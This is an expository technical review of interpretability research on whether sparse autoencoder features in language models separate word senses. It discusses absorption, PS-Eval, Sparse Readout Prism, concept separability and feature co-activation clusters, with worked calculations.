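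Absorption causes a different problem. The general feature survives but fails to fire on some of the words it should cover. The SAE in *A is for Absorption* has a feature that fires on words starting with S, but it does not fire on *short*, where feature 1085 fires instead. The model can still spell the word, and experiments that switched features off showed that feature 1085 carries the first-letter information in this case.

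The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to combine directions that occur together into one feature. Suppose the state for *short* is the sum of two directions at right angles, each with strength 1: one for starting with S and one for the word itself. Two separate features would have activations that sum to 2. Because *short* always starts with S, a single feature that points halfway between them can reconstruct the same state. Its activation would be about 1.41, so the penalty is lower. In a TopK SAE, using a single feature also leaves room for another active feature.

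Peng and colleagues measured how such gaps develop. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature for the initial letter *a* fired on 96% of inputs beginning with *ab* and 99% of those beginning with *as*. In an SAE with 2,048 features, the figures were 24% and 39%, and separate features for *ab* and *as* fired instead on most of the rest. In much wider SAEs, the general feature recovered. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features per text as the largest ones, so a tight limit on active features may be the main cause.

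The same could happen with senses. A feature for *cookies* as food might not activate on "chocolate chip cookies" because a narrower feature for that phrase also represents the food sense. The food feature's inactivity would then be no evidence of whether the model has understood the word.

Gaps also occur without an obvious narrower feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 texts that activate a feature, had a language model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. They did this for an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with a clear interpretation, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations don't explain these failures, because in a blind comparison people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate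 a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. At a given width, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity, which fits Peng and colleagues' explanation for the gaps in their general features. The average across all features may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that needed a long context. They also compared each feature only with its own examples, so a feature that fires on *cookies* in every privacy notice could get a perfect score and still miss the web sense in a programming manual.

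When a feature is inactive, the probability that the word still has that feature's sense depends on how common the sense is. Suppose a feature for the food sense of *cookies* has a sensitivity of 0.86 and a selectivity of 0.98, and 900 of 1,000 uses of the word mean food. The feature is inactive on 126 uses that mean food and 98 that don't, so food is still the more likely sense when the feature is inactive, at 56%. If the two senses were equally common, this probability would fall to about 13%.

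Standard tests can miss such gaps. The *search* feature that Quirke and colleagues describe had perfect interpretability scores, yet it did not activate on some instances of *search* and related words. The test took its negative examples from random text, which seldom contains such cases.

### What happens when a feature changes

The causal condition requires an intervention. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines SAE features in Pythia-70M, a small research model, and Gemma 2 2B, using sentences generated with known values for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area.

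Most features corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier limited to a set number of features kept improving as that number rose, up to at least ten. If word senses behave the same way, a single sense feature will usually be selective but miss some cases, and a group of features will track the sense better. But a feature can look selective just because the list of concepts is short. With four broad concepts, a feature that activated for two senses of *cookies* would have gone unnoticed.

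Mueller and colleagues then set one feature at a time to five times its highest normal activation and measured the effect near the model's output. They chose features by their estimated effect on that output, because Arad and colleagues had found that the features that detect a concept differ from those that control it. The target concept changed as intended, but so did unrelated concepts. The team divided the change in the target by the total change in the unrelated concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.33 in all but one setting. At 0.25, the unrelated changes together were four times as large as the intended one. A few features did much better, scoring above 1.

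These side effects were predictable, since changing two features together produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The researchers take this as evidence that the features act on separate parts of the model's state, and conclude that such separation doesn't prevent a feature from affecting unrelated concepts.

A causal test of a sense feature would have to check for both kinds of effect. Turning down the food feature on *cookies* should make continuations about baking less likely, without much change to what the model predicts after *bread* or in an unrelated sentence. Levinson reports no such test for *too*, *cookies* or *flash*, so the evidence covers only when those features fire, not how they affect the model's predictions.

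## How well features separate senses in tests

Examples such as *cookies* and *flash* show that features sometimes separate the senses of a word, but not how often. Measuring that requires many sentences in which people have already judged the word's meaning. Minegishi and colleagues built their test, PS-Eval (Poly-Semantic Evaluation), from Word-in-Context, a dataset that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados published in 2019. Each item in Word-in-Context has two sentences that share a word, and a label for whether the word means the same in both. PS-Eval keeps items whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. It has 1,112 pairs, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings.

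### Comparing the strongest features

PS-Eval repeats the target word after each sentence so that the model can also use clues that come after the word's first appearance, such as *teeth*. A conference slide by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, shows a sentence followed by "The space means". The researchers take the model's vector at the target word, apparently at the repeated *space*, and put it through the SAE. They then check whether the same feature has the highest activation for both sentences in a pair, and place the pair in one of four cells.

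| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest feature | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Different strongest features | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The scores are

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Accuracy is the share of all pairs in the two correct cells. Because half the pairs have the same meaning, it also equals the average of recall and specificity. These scores measure whether the strongest feature changes when the meaning does, not how sensitive or selective a particular feature is.

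Two useless SAEs provide baselines for the scores. If an SAE's strongest feature is the same on every prompt, its recall is 1, its precision 0.5, its specificity 0 and its F1 0.667. If the strongest feature is instead chosen at random from 24,576, two prompts share it only about once in 24,576 tries, so specificity is almost 1 and F1 almost 0. Accuracy is 0.5 in both cases. Minegishi and colleagues work through the random case, warn against relying on specificity alone, and recommend accuracy or F1 as safer. However, an SAE that ignores the context still gets an F1 of 0.667.

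They also tested three published SAEs that other researchers had trained. The counts below follow from the published rates, so they are approximate.

| SAE | Same meaning: same / different feature | Different meanings: same / different feature | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 523 / 33 | 345 / 211 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-70M | 400 / 156 | 378 / 178 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 411 / 145 | 389 / 167 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
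| One feature for every prompt | 556 / 0 | 556 / 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Random feature | 0 / 556 | 0 / 556 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

GPT-2's SAE has a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38. Its strongest feature rarely changes when the meaning stays the same, but it also stays the same in 345 of the 556 pairs with different meanings. A change is therefore more informative than a match. The meanings differ in 211 of the 244 pairs (86%) whose strongest features differ, but match in only 523 of the 868 pairs (60%) whose strongest features match. The 86% figure depends on the share of pairs that differ in meaning, and would fall to 61% if 80% of pairs had the same meaning.

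The SAEs for Pythia and Gemma hardly beat guessing. Tossing a coin for each pair would match Gemma's accuracy of 0.52 about one time in ten. Both SAEs have a lower F1 than the SAE with one feature for everything.

These results don't show that Gemma 2 2B is worse than GPT-2 at telling senses apart, because the GPT-2 SAE covers layer 4 and the Gemma SAE covers layer 20. At layer 20, the vector may contain less information about the current word and more about the next one. The Pythia SAE's file name suggests that it covers attention outputs instead of the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to tune SAE settings separately for each model.

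### Width and type of SAE

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small, mostly at layer 4. Accuracy rose from 0.60 with 8 times as many features as the state has dimensions to 0.63 at 16 times, 0.66 at 32 times and 0.67 at 64 times, then slipped to 0.66 at 128 times. They conclude that accuracy levels off at around 64 times, or 49,152 features. But the gain from 32 to 64 times is only about nine pairs out of 1,112, and at layer 6 accuracy was still rising at 128 times, where it reached 0.67. Adding features clearly helps when the SAE is narrow, but it is uncertain where accuracy levels off.

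By default, the researchers trained these SAEs on text from Word-in-Context, without the labels. Training on general web text instead raised recall and lowered precision at all three widths they compared. Uses of a word with the same meaning shared a feature more often, but a shared feature was weaker evidence that the meaning was the same.

Sparsity helped too. An autoencoder without the sparsity penalty scored lower on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with the largest drop in recall.

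Another comparison is harder to interpret. For pairs with different meanings, the two lists of SAE activations had a larger cosine distance than the model's two vectors. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE disentangles the meanings. However, the encoder subtracts a constant vector from every state and sets most entries to zero, which would tend to increase the distance between any two lists. To show that the extra distance comes from meaning, the researchers would also have to compare pairs with the same meaning.

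The study's most emphasised result concerns the choice of activation function. JumpReLU and TopK usually give a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than ReLU, but they had a lower F1 on PS-Eval. At layer 4, ReLU scored 0.76, the best JumpReLU SAE with a learned threshold scored 0.667, and three TopK SAEs scored between 0.62 and 0.655. Minegishi and colleagues argue that SAE researchers may be optimising the wrong thing.

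F1 alone doesn't show how these SAEs behave. The JumpReLU SAE matches the score of an SAE that uses the same feature for every prompt because it behaves almost exactly like one. Its recall is 0.995 and its precision is 0.50, so the prompts share a strongest feature in about 553 of the 556 same-meaning pairs and about 553 of the 556 different-meaning pairs.

The TopK SAE with 384 active features has a slightly lower F1, 0.655, but separates meanings far better. Its recall of 0.62 and precision of 0.69 imply that about 345 same-meaning pairs share a feature, compared with only about 152 different-meaning pairs. Its accuracy is therefore about 0.67, matching the best result in the test of widths. At layer 6 the same setting has an accuracy of only about 0.52, so this result may not be typical of TopK SAEs.

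The ReLU SAE's F1 of 0.76 and reported recall of 0.90 imply an accuracy of about 0.72, yet no ReLU SAE in the test of widths at layer 4 exceeded 0.67. The figures probably come from different training runs or settings. ReLU may still be the best of the three, but its lead is less certain than the F1 ranking suggests.

The SAEs also differed in sparsity. On average, 531 features were active per token with ReLU and between 729 and 831 with JumpReLU, although the state has 768 dimensions. Google's published JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B are much sparser. The four that Fereidouni and colleagues used have between 93 and 285 active features. The poor result for JumpReLU may therefore be due more to these particular SAEs than to the activation function.

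### Layers and attention

To find out where GPT-2 separates senses, Minegishi and colleagues trained an SAE on each of its 12 layers and compared the SAEs' specificity. Specificity rose from around layer 6, and they conclude that the model gradually determines a word's meaning as the layers go deeper. At layer 4, an SAE for the attention output had much higher specificity than SAEs for the MLP output or the residual stream, but a lower F1. They conclude that attention helps to distinguish meanings.

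Both conclusions are plausible, since only attention brings in information from other words. But specificity is the score that a random SAE maximises, and it rises whenever the strongest feature changes more often, whether or not the meaning has changed. The attention output at *space* consists largely of information from other positions, so it should vary between any two sentences, even when the sense is the same. The lower F1 fits this explanation.

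Accuracy gives less support to the claim about depth. It was lower at layer 6 than at layer 4 for four of the five SAE widths, and higher only at the largest. For the other layers, Minegishi and colleagues rely on specificity. They report that reconstruction error and the number of active features also rose with depth. With more features active, the strongest one may change more easily for reasons unrelated to the word's sense.

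### What the strongest feature is about

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge PS-Eval's main weakness, which is that the feature with the highest activation may represent something other than the word's meaning. They suggest that comparing all the active features would be a better test.

Minegishi and colleagues applied the logit lens to the strongest feature for *ball* in a sentence about a dance and in one about a billiard ball. For the billiard ball, the top tokens include *handler*, *player* and *hand*, which fit sports. For the dance, they include *oons*, *oon*, *istics* and *park*. The researchers interpret the dance feature as representing a formal event, but all four tokens complete longer words that start with *ball* (*balloons*, *balloon*, *ballistics* and *ballpark*), so the feature seems to be about spelling. PS-Eval still counts the pair as a success because the two strongest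 features differ.

An SAE can also fail the test even when it has a feature for each sense. Suppose that a spelling feature fires at 10 on both uses of *ball*, while a dance feature fires at 6 in one sentence and a sports feature fires at 6 in the other. The strongest feature is the same both times, so PS-Eval counts an error. If the SAE has two features for one sense, such as Levinson's two for web cookies, a small change in context could change which one is stronger, and two uses of the same sense would then be wrongly counted as different.

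PS-Eval therefore measures how well a simple rule works when applied to an SAE, so a low score doesn't show that the SAE lacks sense features. Minegishi and colleagues also don't report how accurately GPT-2's own state separates the same pairs. Without that, it's hard to tell how many errors come from the SAE and how many from GPT-2, a small model that may not represent the word's meaning correctly.

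### Sense features in the unembedding matrix

*Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better test results. It looks for features in the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the model's final state. *Bug* has only one row, whether the model is about to use it to mean an insect or a software fault.

He and colleagues train a TopK SAE on these rows, not on the states that a model passes through as it processes text. The SAE writes the row of token v as

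w_v = μ + Σ_i z_v,i d_i + r_v

where μ is the average row, the d_i are feature directions that all tokens share, and r_v is what the SAE fails to reconstruct. The coefficients z_v,i are never negative, and in the main experiments at most 256 of them are above zero for any token. This is close to what Arora and colleagues did with fixed word vectors. Training also includes a term that keeps the logit of the model's top token close to its original value.

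For a state h, the token's logit then splits into parts:

h · w_v = h · μ + Σ_i z_v,i (h · d_i) + h · r_v

Each term z_v,i (h · d_i) is the contribution of one feature, and it can be negative. The coefficients for *bug* are the same in every sentence, so context can change a contribution only by changing h · d_i. Suppose *bug* has a coefficient of 2 on an insect feature and 3 on a software feature. In a text about gardens, h · d_i might be 4 for the insect feature and 0.5 for the software feature, giving contributions of 8 and 1.5. In a text about programming, the values might be 0.5 and 4, giving contributions of 1 and 12.

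In tests, features often separate a word's senses. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives *bug* a logit 20.37 higher than *insect*. The features account for 20.43 of the difference, and the unexplained part is −0.06. The features that most favour *bug* are about software defects. When the prompt is about a child watching something tiny and crawling, features for mosquitoes and bees favour *bug* over *error*. But another feature seems to mix the two senses, since its top tokens include both *beetle* and *buggy*.

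### Predicting senses on CoarseWSD-20

He and colleagues then tested the features on CoarseWSD-20, a dataset that Loureiro and colleagues published in 2021. It has 33,566 contexts for 20 ambiguous words, divided into fixed training and test sets. Each context is labeled with the word's intended sense, and the senses are coarse.

The test works as follows:

1. He and colleagues put each context into a fixed template that ends just before the ambiguous word. They calculate each feature's contribution to the word's logit at that point, even if the model would have predicted a different word.
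2. They put all features on a common scale, using each one's mean and standard deviation in the training contexts for that word.
3. For each sense, they choose the eight features whose average contribution differs most between training contexts with that sense and those with the word's other senses.
4. For a test context, they add up the eight contributions for each sense and choose the sense with the highest total.

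The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers for each sense of a word, averaged over the word's senses, so rare senses count as much as common ones. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on a word with two senses and 33% on a word with three. Doing this across all 20 words would score 41%, so most of the words must have only a few senses.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
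|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Eight features, shuffled training labels | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| All feature contributions | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Full state | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

The Llama test used only the 13 words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. The last row comes from a simple classifier that compares the model's whole state with the average state for each sense.

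The states clearly contain information about a word's sense, and eight features per sense recover most of it. When the labels are shuffled, features chosen by the same procedure do no better than always giving one answer, so the success isn't a side effect of picking eight features from a large set. Smaller groups also worked. For every word, even one feature per sense did better than always choosing the most common sense.

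Using all the contributions raises accuracy by about 5 points for the two Qwen models and 9 for the Llama model, so some of the information about sense is in features outside the chosen groups. This fits the result of a separate test on Qwen3.5-2B, where it typically took 76 features to make up 80% of the total contribution to a score.

Individual features also depend on the training run. When He and colleagues retrained the SAE for Qwen3.5-2B with different random starting points, the tokens of one feature were often divided among several features in another run. Recovering a median of 83–90% of those tokens took up to three features. A feature for software bugs in one SAE may therefore have no exact counterpart in another. A group of features is more stable, which is another reason to use eight features instead of one.

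Removing a feature's direction from the final state changed the difference between two logits roughly as the feature's contribution predicted. The r² between predicted and actual changes was between 0.83 and 0.93 in all six models tested, although the actual change was often larger than predicted in the Qwen models. Because this intervention affects only the last multiplication, which produces the logits, it can't show whether the model used that direction earlier to work out the sense.

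### Why the two tests disagree

An accuracy of 0.66 on PS-Eval and a balanced accuracy of 90% on CoarseWSD-20 aren't measurements of the same thing, and the way PS-Eval uses pairs explains part of the gap. To judge a pair correctly, a method has to get both sentences right, or both wrong. Take a word with two senses and a method that identifies the sense of any sentence with probability p, independently of the other sentence. It judges a pair correctly with probability

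p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9, pair accuracy is only 0.82, and a pair accuracy of 0.66 corresponds to p = 0.78. That 0.78 is only a rough guide, because PS-Eval's errors include far more missed differences than missed matches. Still, the format alone makes PS-Eval's figures look worse.

The use of labels probably matters more. The rule in PS-Eval always takes the feature with the highest activation, without using labels to identify which features go with which sense. He and colleagues use labelled examples to find features that differ between senses. They would not choose a spelling feature, however large its contribution, because it contributes about equally to *bug* in both senses. In PS-Eval, that same feature could have the highest activation on every prompt, and the rule would then ignore all the others.

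Using a group of eight features also helps when one stays inactive in an unusual context, because the other seven can still identify the sense. PS-Eval counts only one feature, so others can't make up for it if it stays inactive.

Some senses are harder to tell apart than others. One different-meaning pair in PS-Eval uses *save* in "This will save you a lot of time" and in a sentence about saving old photographs in a drawer. Both uses involve keeping something, and some dictionaries might treat them as closely related. The insect and software-fault senses of *bug* are much easier to tell apart, and the coarse senses in CoarseWSD-20 are meant to be similarly distinct. PS-Eval covers many more words, though, while He and colleagues tested at most 20 and chose features for each word separately.

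The two kinds of feature also describe the model's state at different points. PS-Eval's features describe the state at a word already in the text. He and colleagues start from the unembedding matrix and measure how the state before the word would support it as the next token. In many contexts the model wasn't about to produce the word. The word's median rank among all tokens was 10 for Qwen3.5-9B, 174 for Qwen3.5-2B and 1,131 for the Llama model. The features still distinguished the senses, but that doesn't show that an ordinary SAE would have similar features firing on the word itself.

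The models also differ. GPT-2 small dates from 2019, and the Qwen3.5 models from 2026. Size alone can't explain the gap in results, because Gemma 2 2B is far larger than GPT-2 small but did worse on PS-Eval.

To isolate the effect of labels, researchers could train an ordinary SAE on the model's internal states and choose a few features per sense from labelled contexts in the same way, a method known as sparse probing. Berend's experiment with BERT was similar, but it used sparse coding and every active direction, so it doesn't show how well one feature, or eight, would separate senses.

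### Measuring separation by activation strength

PS-Eval counts only which feature is strongest, so it misses a feature that fires on both senses at clearly different strengths. The concept separability score of Fereidouni and colleagues covers this case. For one neuron or feature and k concepts, let f_i be the distribution of its activations on examples of concept i, and let M be the average of the k distributions. The score starts from the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

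JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ_i H(f_i)

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the concepts produce the same activations, M is equal to each f_i and the divergence is zero. If their activations never overlap, it reaches its maximum, log₂ k. The score for the unit is

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

which runs from 0 to 1, and the score for a layer is the average over all its units.

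For example, if a feature that is either on or off fires on 90% of the examples of one concept and 10% of those of another, the entropy of M is 1 bit and that of each f_i is 0.47 bits, so D is √0.53, or 0.73. If the rates are 60% and 40%, D is only 0.17.

Fereidouni and colleagues calculated the score for five sets of concepts: parts of speech, types of name, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons averaged between 0.31 and 0.41. SAEs with about 16,000 features and 116 active at a time averaged between 0.43 and 0.65, and those with about 65,000 features and 93 active averaged between 0.45 and 0.71. SAEs of the same width scored lower when more features were active. For parts of speech, the narrower SAE scored 0.54 with 116 active features and 0.43 with 285. In a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, SAE features also scored higher than neurons on all five sets.

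Some of this increase may come from the units that score 1 automatically because they fire for only one concept. Another of their measurements avoids this problem by using only the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept. For parts of speech, all four concepts shared about 38% of these neurons, compared with about 18% of the narrower SAE's features. The SAE is clearly better, but nearly a fifth of its strongest features still don't distinguish a noun from a verb by whether they fire. This fits the many shared features in PS-Eval.

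They also tested whether higher separability goes with more precise control. To remove a concept, they reduced each activation according to how likely its value was to come from that concept. Across this method and three other methods of partial suppression, separability had a correlation of 0.77 with the difference between the drop in accuracy on the target concept and the drop on the others.

The advantage of SAEs over neurons is less clear for parts of speech than for news topics. With the wider SAE, the researchers' method lowered accuracy by 62 percentage points on the target news topic and by 2 on the others, compared with 36 and 1 with neurons. For parts of speech, the drops were 58 and 28 points with the SAE and 28 and 5 with neurons. The gap between the two drops, which is the measure Fereidouni and colleagues use, is still larger with the SAE. But the unintended drop, as a share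 of the intended one, was more than twice as large with the SAE as with neurons.

Parts of speech are the closest of the five sets to word senses, and they can sometimes separate a word's senses, as with *left* in BERT. They can't separate the river and financial senses of *bank*, since both are nouns. The part-of-speech examples came from XL-WSD, a collection built to test word sense disambiguation, so researchers could use similar data to calculate separability for the senses of one word at a time.

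## Why several features fire on one word

A sense feature is never the only feature active on a word. In a 2024 study of which SAE features fire together, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found about 30 active per token in the wider SAEs for GPT-2 small, even after ignoring weak activations. Thirty features make 435 pairs, so hundreds of pairs fire together on almost any word. Most of them concern grammar, spelling, position or subject matter and have nothing to do with competing senses. Co-activation alone is therefore very weak evidence of ambiguity. A pair that fires together more often than chance predicts is more interesting, but ambiguity is only one of several possible reasons for it.

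### Measuring co-activation

If two features fire independently of each other, the share of tokens on which both fire is the product of their separate shares:

expected rate = p(i) · p(j)

Suppose one feature fires on 1% of tokens and another on 2%. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.02% of tokens, or 200 in a million. If they fire together on 5,000 in a million, that is 25 times the expected number.

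Another common measure is Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard(i, j) = tokens on which both fire / tokens on which at least one fires

The Jaccard similarity is 0 for features that never fire together and 1 for features that always do. In the example it is 5,000 / (10,000 + 20,000 − 5,000), or 0.2.

The two measures can disagree. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, which is above 0.2, even though they fire together as often as chance predicts. Jaccard similarity can also be low when one feature fires only on tokens where the other does. If a feature for dogs fires on 100 tokens, and a feature for animals fires on the same 100 and 900 others, their similarity is 0.1. The overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists among its measures for SAE features, divides the number of shared tokens by the count of the rarer feature,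 which gives 1.

Word senses need a different baseline, because sharing a word is enough to make two features fire together more often than chance across a corpus. Suppose *how* makes up 0.1% of a corpus, and two features fire only on *how*, each on 30% of its uses and independently of each other. They fire together on 9% of its uses, or 90 tokens in a million. If they were independent across the whole corpus, they would fire together on only 0.09 tokens in a million. The thousandfold excess comes entirely from the word they share. To find out whether two senses mix unusually often, a researcher would have to calculate the chance rate from uses of *how* alone. Good sense features should then fire together less often than chance, because most uses of a word have one sense.

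### Clusters in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Clarke and colleagues used published SAEs for layers 0 and 8 of GPT-2 small and for four layers of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 came in seven widths, from 768 to 49,152 features. To reduce noise, they counted a GPT-2 feature as active only if its activation was above 1.5. This cut-off also excludes any feature for a second sense that fires more weakly.

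They then computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair of features and drew a graph with a point for each feature and a link for each similarity. At first, a typical feature had many weak links. The researchers removed the weakest ones, choosing a threshold that left no connected group with more than 200 features. Most features then had no links, and a small fraction formed clusters.

Many pairs of features fired together less often than the rate expected by chance, p(i)p(j), and some more often. Wider SAEs had lower rates of co-activation and fewer pairs above chance. Their clusters were also smaller and held a smaller share of the features, although this share eventually levelled off. Clarke's *Compositionality and Ambiguity* describes the clusters as a phenomenon of small SAEs with coarse-grained features. Cluster sizes are hard to compare between SAEs if each has its own threshold for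 removing links, but the drop in co-activation rates doesn't depend on that threshold.

Clarke and colleagues collected passages that activate a cluster to see what it responds to. In a cluster of five features, each token has a list of five activations. The researchers used principal component analysis to find the combinations of features along which these lists vary most, then plotted the tokens along two combinations at a time. Tokens on which a single feature dominates tend to lie at the corners of the plot, and tokens with mixed activations lie between them.

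### The uses of "how"

One cluster, number 787, consists of five features from a layer-8 SAE for GPT-2 with about 24,600 features. They fire mostly on *how*, and the corners of the plot correspond to three uses of the word:

- degree, as in "I think it shows just how difficult this issue is"
- manner, as in guidelines on "how doctors can ethically use" something
- a question, as in "How did you guys meet?"

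Degree and questions have one main feature each, while manner has two. None of the features covers exclamations such as "How very interesting!".

Clarke and colleagues looked at tokens along the line from one corner to another. Between the question and degree corners, the question and degree features share most of the activation, and the other features in the cluster fire weakly. One passage in the middle contains "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that several features fire here because the word has several potential readings, and that the mixture might be a useful measure of the model's uncertainty about a word's meaning.

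The evidence that mixed activation reflects the model's uncertainty is that passages in the middle of the plot seem harder to classify, which the researchers judged by reading examples. They did not measure the model's uncertainty independently, for instance from its predictions for the next word, or ask people to rate how ambiguous the passages were. The gradual shift from one feature to the other does not support this interpretation, because the plot places tokens by their activations, so tokens between two corners will tend to have mixed activations whatever the cause.

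A passage can also be ambiguous at *how* and become clear later. GPT-2 has read only as far as *how* when these features fire, so later words can't affect them. Among the passages for manner, Clarke and colleagues list "soon to draw conclusions about how much wetland methane emissions". Someone who judged the full sentence would say this use is clearly about degree, but uncertainty at *how* was reasonable for the model because "conclusions about how" could have introduced either manner or degree.

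The three uses can also overlap. Another passage listed among the questions, "How bad is his rampage", asks about degree. If earlier sentences had made it clear that a question about an amount was coming, the question feature and the degree feature could both fire without any uncertainty.

### Possessive apostrophes

Cluster 4334, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on possessive endings. Clarke and colleagues identify three corners: inanimate things ("the square lattice's" threshold), specific people or groups ("Fisher's exact test") and generic people ("the sellers' promise"). Between corners, one feature's activation falls roughly in a straight line as another's rises. They interpret this as the same pattern seen with *how*, where features fire together more strongly when a token is ambiguous.

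Their examples don't fit these labels very well. The corner for generic people includes "Jones'" and "Majors'", which are names, and all eight of its examples have an apostrophe after a final *s*. The corner for specific people includes "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals", and all eight of its examples are singular words followed by *'s*. The two features may therefore differ in spelling, or in whether the phrase is a name or title, as much as in the kind of owner. A phrase like "the defendant's case" names a generic person and has a singular ending, so it might activate both features even though no reader would find it ambiguous.

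The examples are also hand-picked. In Gemma, the researchers looked through clusters of five to seven features for cases they could interpret. They report many apparent cases of disambiguation in both models, but this kind of search can't show what share of clusters, or of mixed activations, comes from ambiguity. They also found Gemma's clusters harder to interpret than GPT-2's, and a token's most active features were less likely to belong to the cluster in Gemma. So a mixture within the cluster may be only a small part of what the SAE detects on that word.

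### Features that combine into one meaning

Clarke and colleagues describe clusters in which a mixture has one definite meaning. They call this composition. Cluster 4740, also from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on *of* in phrases about amounts. One feature fires on nearly all of these phrases. The others respond to "some of", "all of" and "one of" followed by a number, as in "one of five members".

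On "most of", the "some of" and "all of" features fire together. Their relative strength follows the amount described. The phrase tends to be "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger. On phrases such as "each of", the "all of" feature fires with the feature for "one of" and a number.

In "most of" and "each of", the word before *of* already gives the amount, so the mixture of features does not show uncertainty about it. On "most of", the features for "some" and "all" fire together, which fits an amount between the two.

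Composition can be hard to recognise when researchers look at features one at a time. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, a cluster has one feature for each day of the week and an eighth that seems to duplicate the Tuesday feature. The Friday feature fires on *Friday* with a space before it. When the token has no space, the Friday feature and the eighth feature fire about equally. Within the cluster, the eighth feature marks the missing space. Someone who had labelled it "Tuesday" might conclude that the model had confused Friday with Tuesday.

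Gemma has a similar cluster for verbs. One feature distinguishes the past from the present, and two others distinguish *start* from *begin*, so *began* activates a combination of them.

Adding context is one way to tell composition from ambiguity. If the mixture on *how* comes from uncertainty about its use, a clue earlier in the text should weaken one of the features. The mixture on "most of" should stay even if earlier text makes the amount clear. Clarke and colleagues didn't run this comparison, but they sorted the passages containing phrases with *of* by wording and showed that each group had its own typical mixture. They report no such grouping for *how*.

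### General features and special cases

A feature for dogs and a feature for animals should both fire on *dog*, because a dog is an animal. The general feature is often called the parent and the specific one the child. The two don't represent competing readings of the word. The dog feature hardly ever fires without the animal feature, so their overlap coefficient is close to 1. By contrast, features for two senses of a word should each fire without the other when the context is clear.

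SAEs often fail to separate parent features from their children. One such failure is absorption, where the parent does not fire on some cases it should cover. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes another, in which an SAE with too few features blends correlated directions into one feature. The paper studies this in toy models, where the true directions are known.

The simplest toy model has two directions at right angles, a parent and a child, in a 50-dimensional space, and the SAE has only one feature. The parent is present in a quarter of the data. The child appears only with the parent, in a fifth of those cases. Ideally, the feature would point along the parent direction alone, but it also leaned towards the child, with a cosine about a quarter as large as its cosine with the parent. Raising the sparsity penalty didn't help, since the feature fires on the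 same data whether or not it leans towards the child.

The squared error in the training loss causes this. When an SAE can't represent both directions, it gets a lower average error by partly reconstructing both than by reconstructing one perfectly. Absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as SAEs get wider.

Chanin and colleagues then let the second direction occur without the first. It occurred 20% of the time when the first was present and 10% of the time when it was absent, so the two directions were now only correlated, as many topics and meanings are. The feature still blended them when the sparsity penalty was low, but not when it was high. An SAE with two features learned both directions correctly.

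A blended feature can produce what looks like a weak second reading. Suppose, as in the first toy model, that a feature's direction is the first direction plus a quarter of the second, scaled to unit length, and that the feature has no threshold. Its activation is 0.97 when only the first direction is present and 0.24 when only the second is. A researcher who has named the feature after the first direction would see it fire weakly on a token where that direction is absent, and could mistake the SAE's blending of the two directions for uncertainty in the model.

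To measure blending in SAEs for real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old features had blended in parts of missing ones, their directions should shift more along the new features' directions than along random ones. In Gemma 2 2B, this happened at every width from 128 to 65,536 features, though the effect was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer.

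In one case they added a single feature, which came to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction fires on *rel*, an attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. The *rel* feature had apparently been carrying part of the stylesheet direction. Adding features can also test a suspicious mixture. If the weak activation disappears although the sentence and the language model are the same, the SAE probably produced it.

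### Features too coarse for the distinction

Even without blending, a narrow SAE may need several features where a wide one needs only one. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, a small SAE has one feature for red and one for circles, while a larger SAE has a feature for red circles. The small SAE has to activate both of its features for a red circle, whether or not the model itself builds red circles from two parts.

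A cluster of five features in GPT-2 that fires on short web links may be a real case of this. The features fire on the random characters after the site's name, such as those in a Twitter link. Four of them fire on different stretches of the string, and the fifth mainly marks lower-case letters. Together they distinguish adjacent positions in strings of about ten characters. A wider SAE could give each position its own feature, and the mixtures would disappear.

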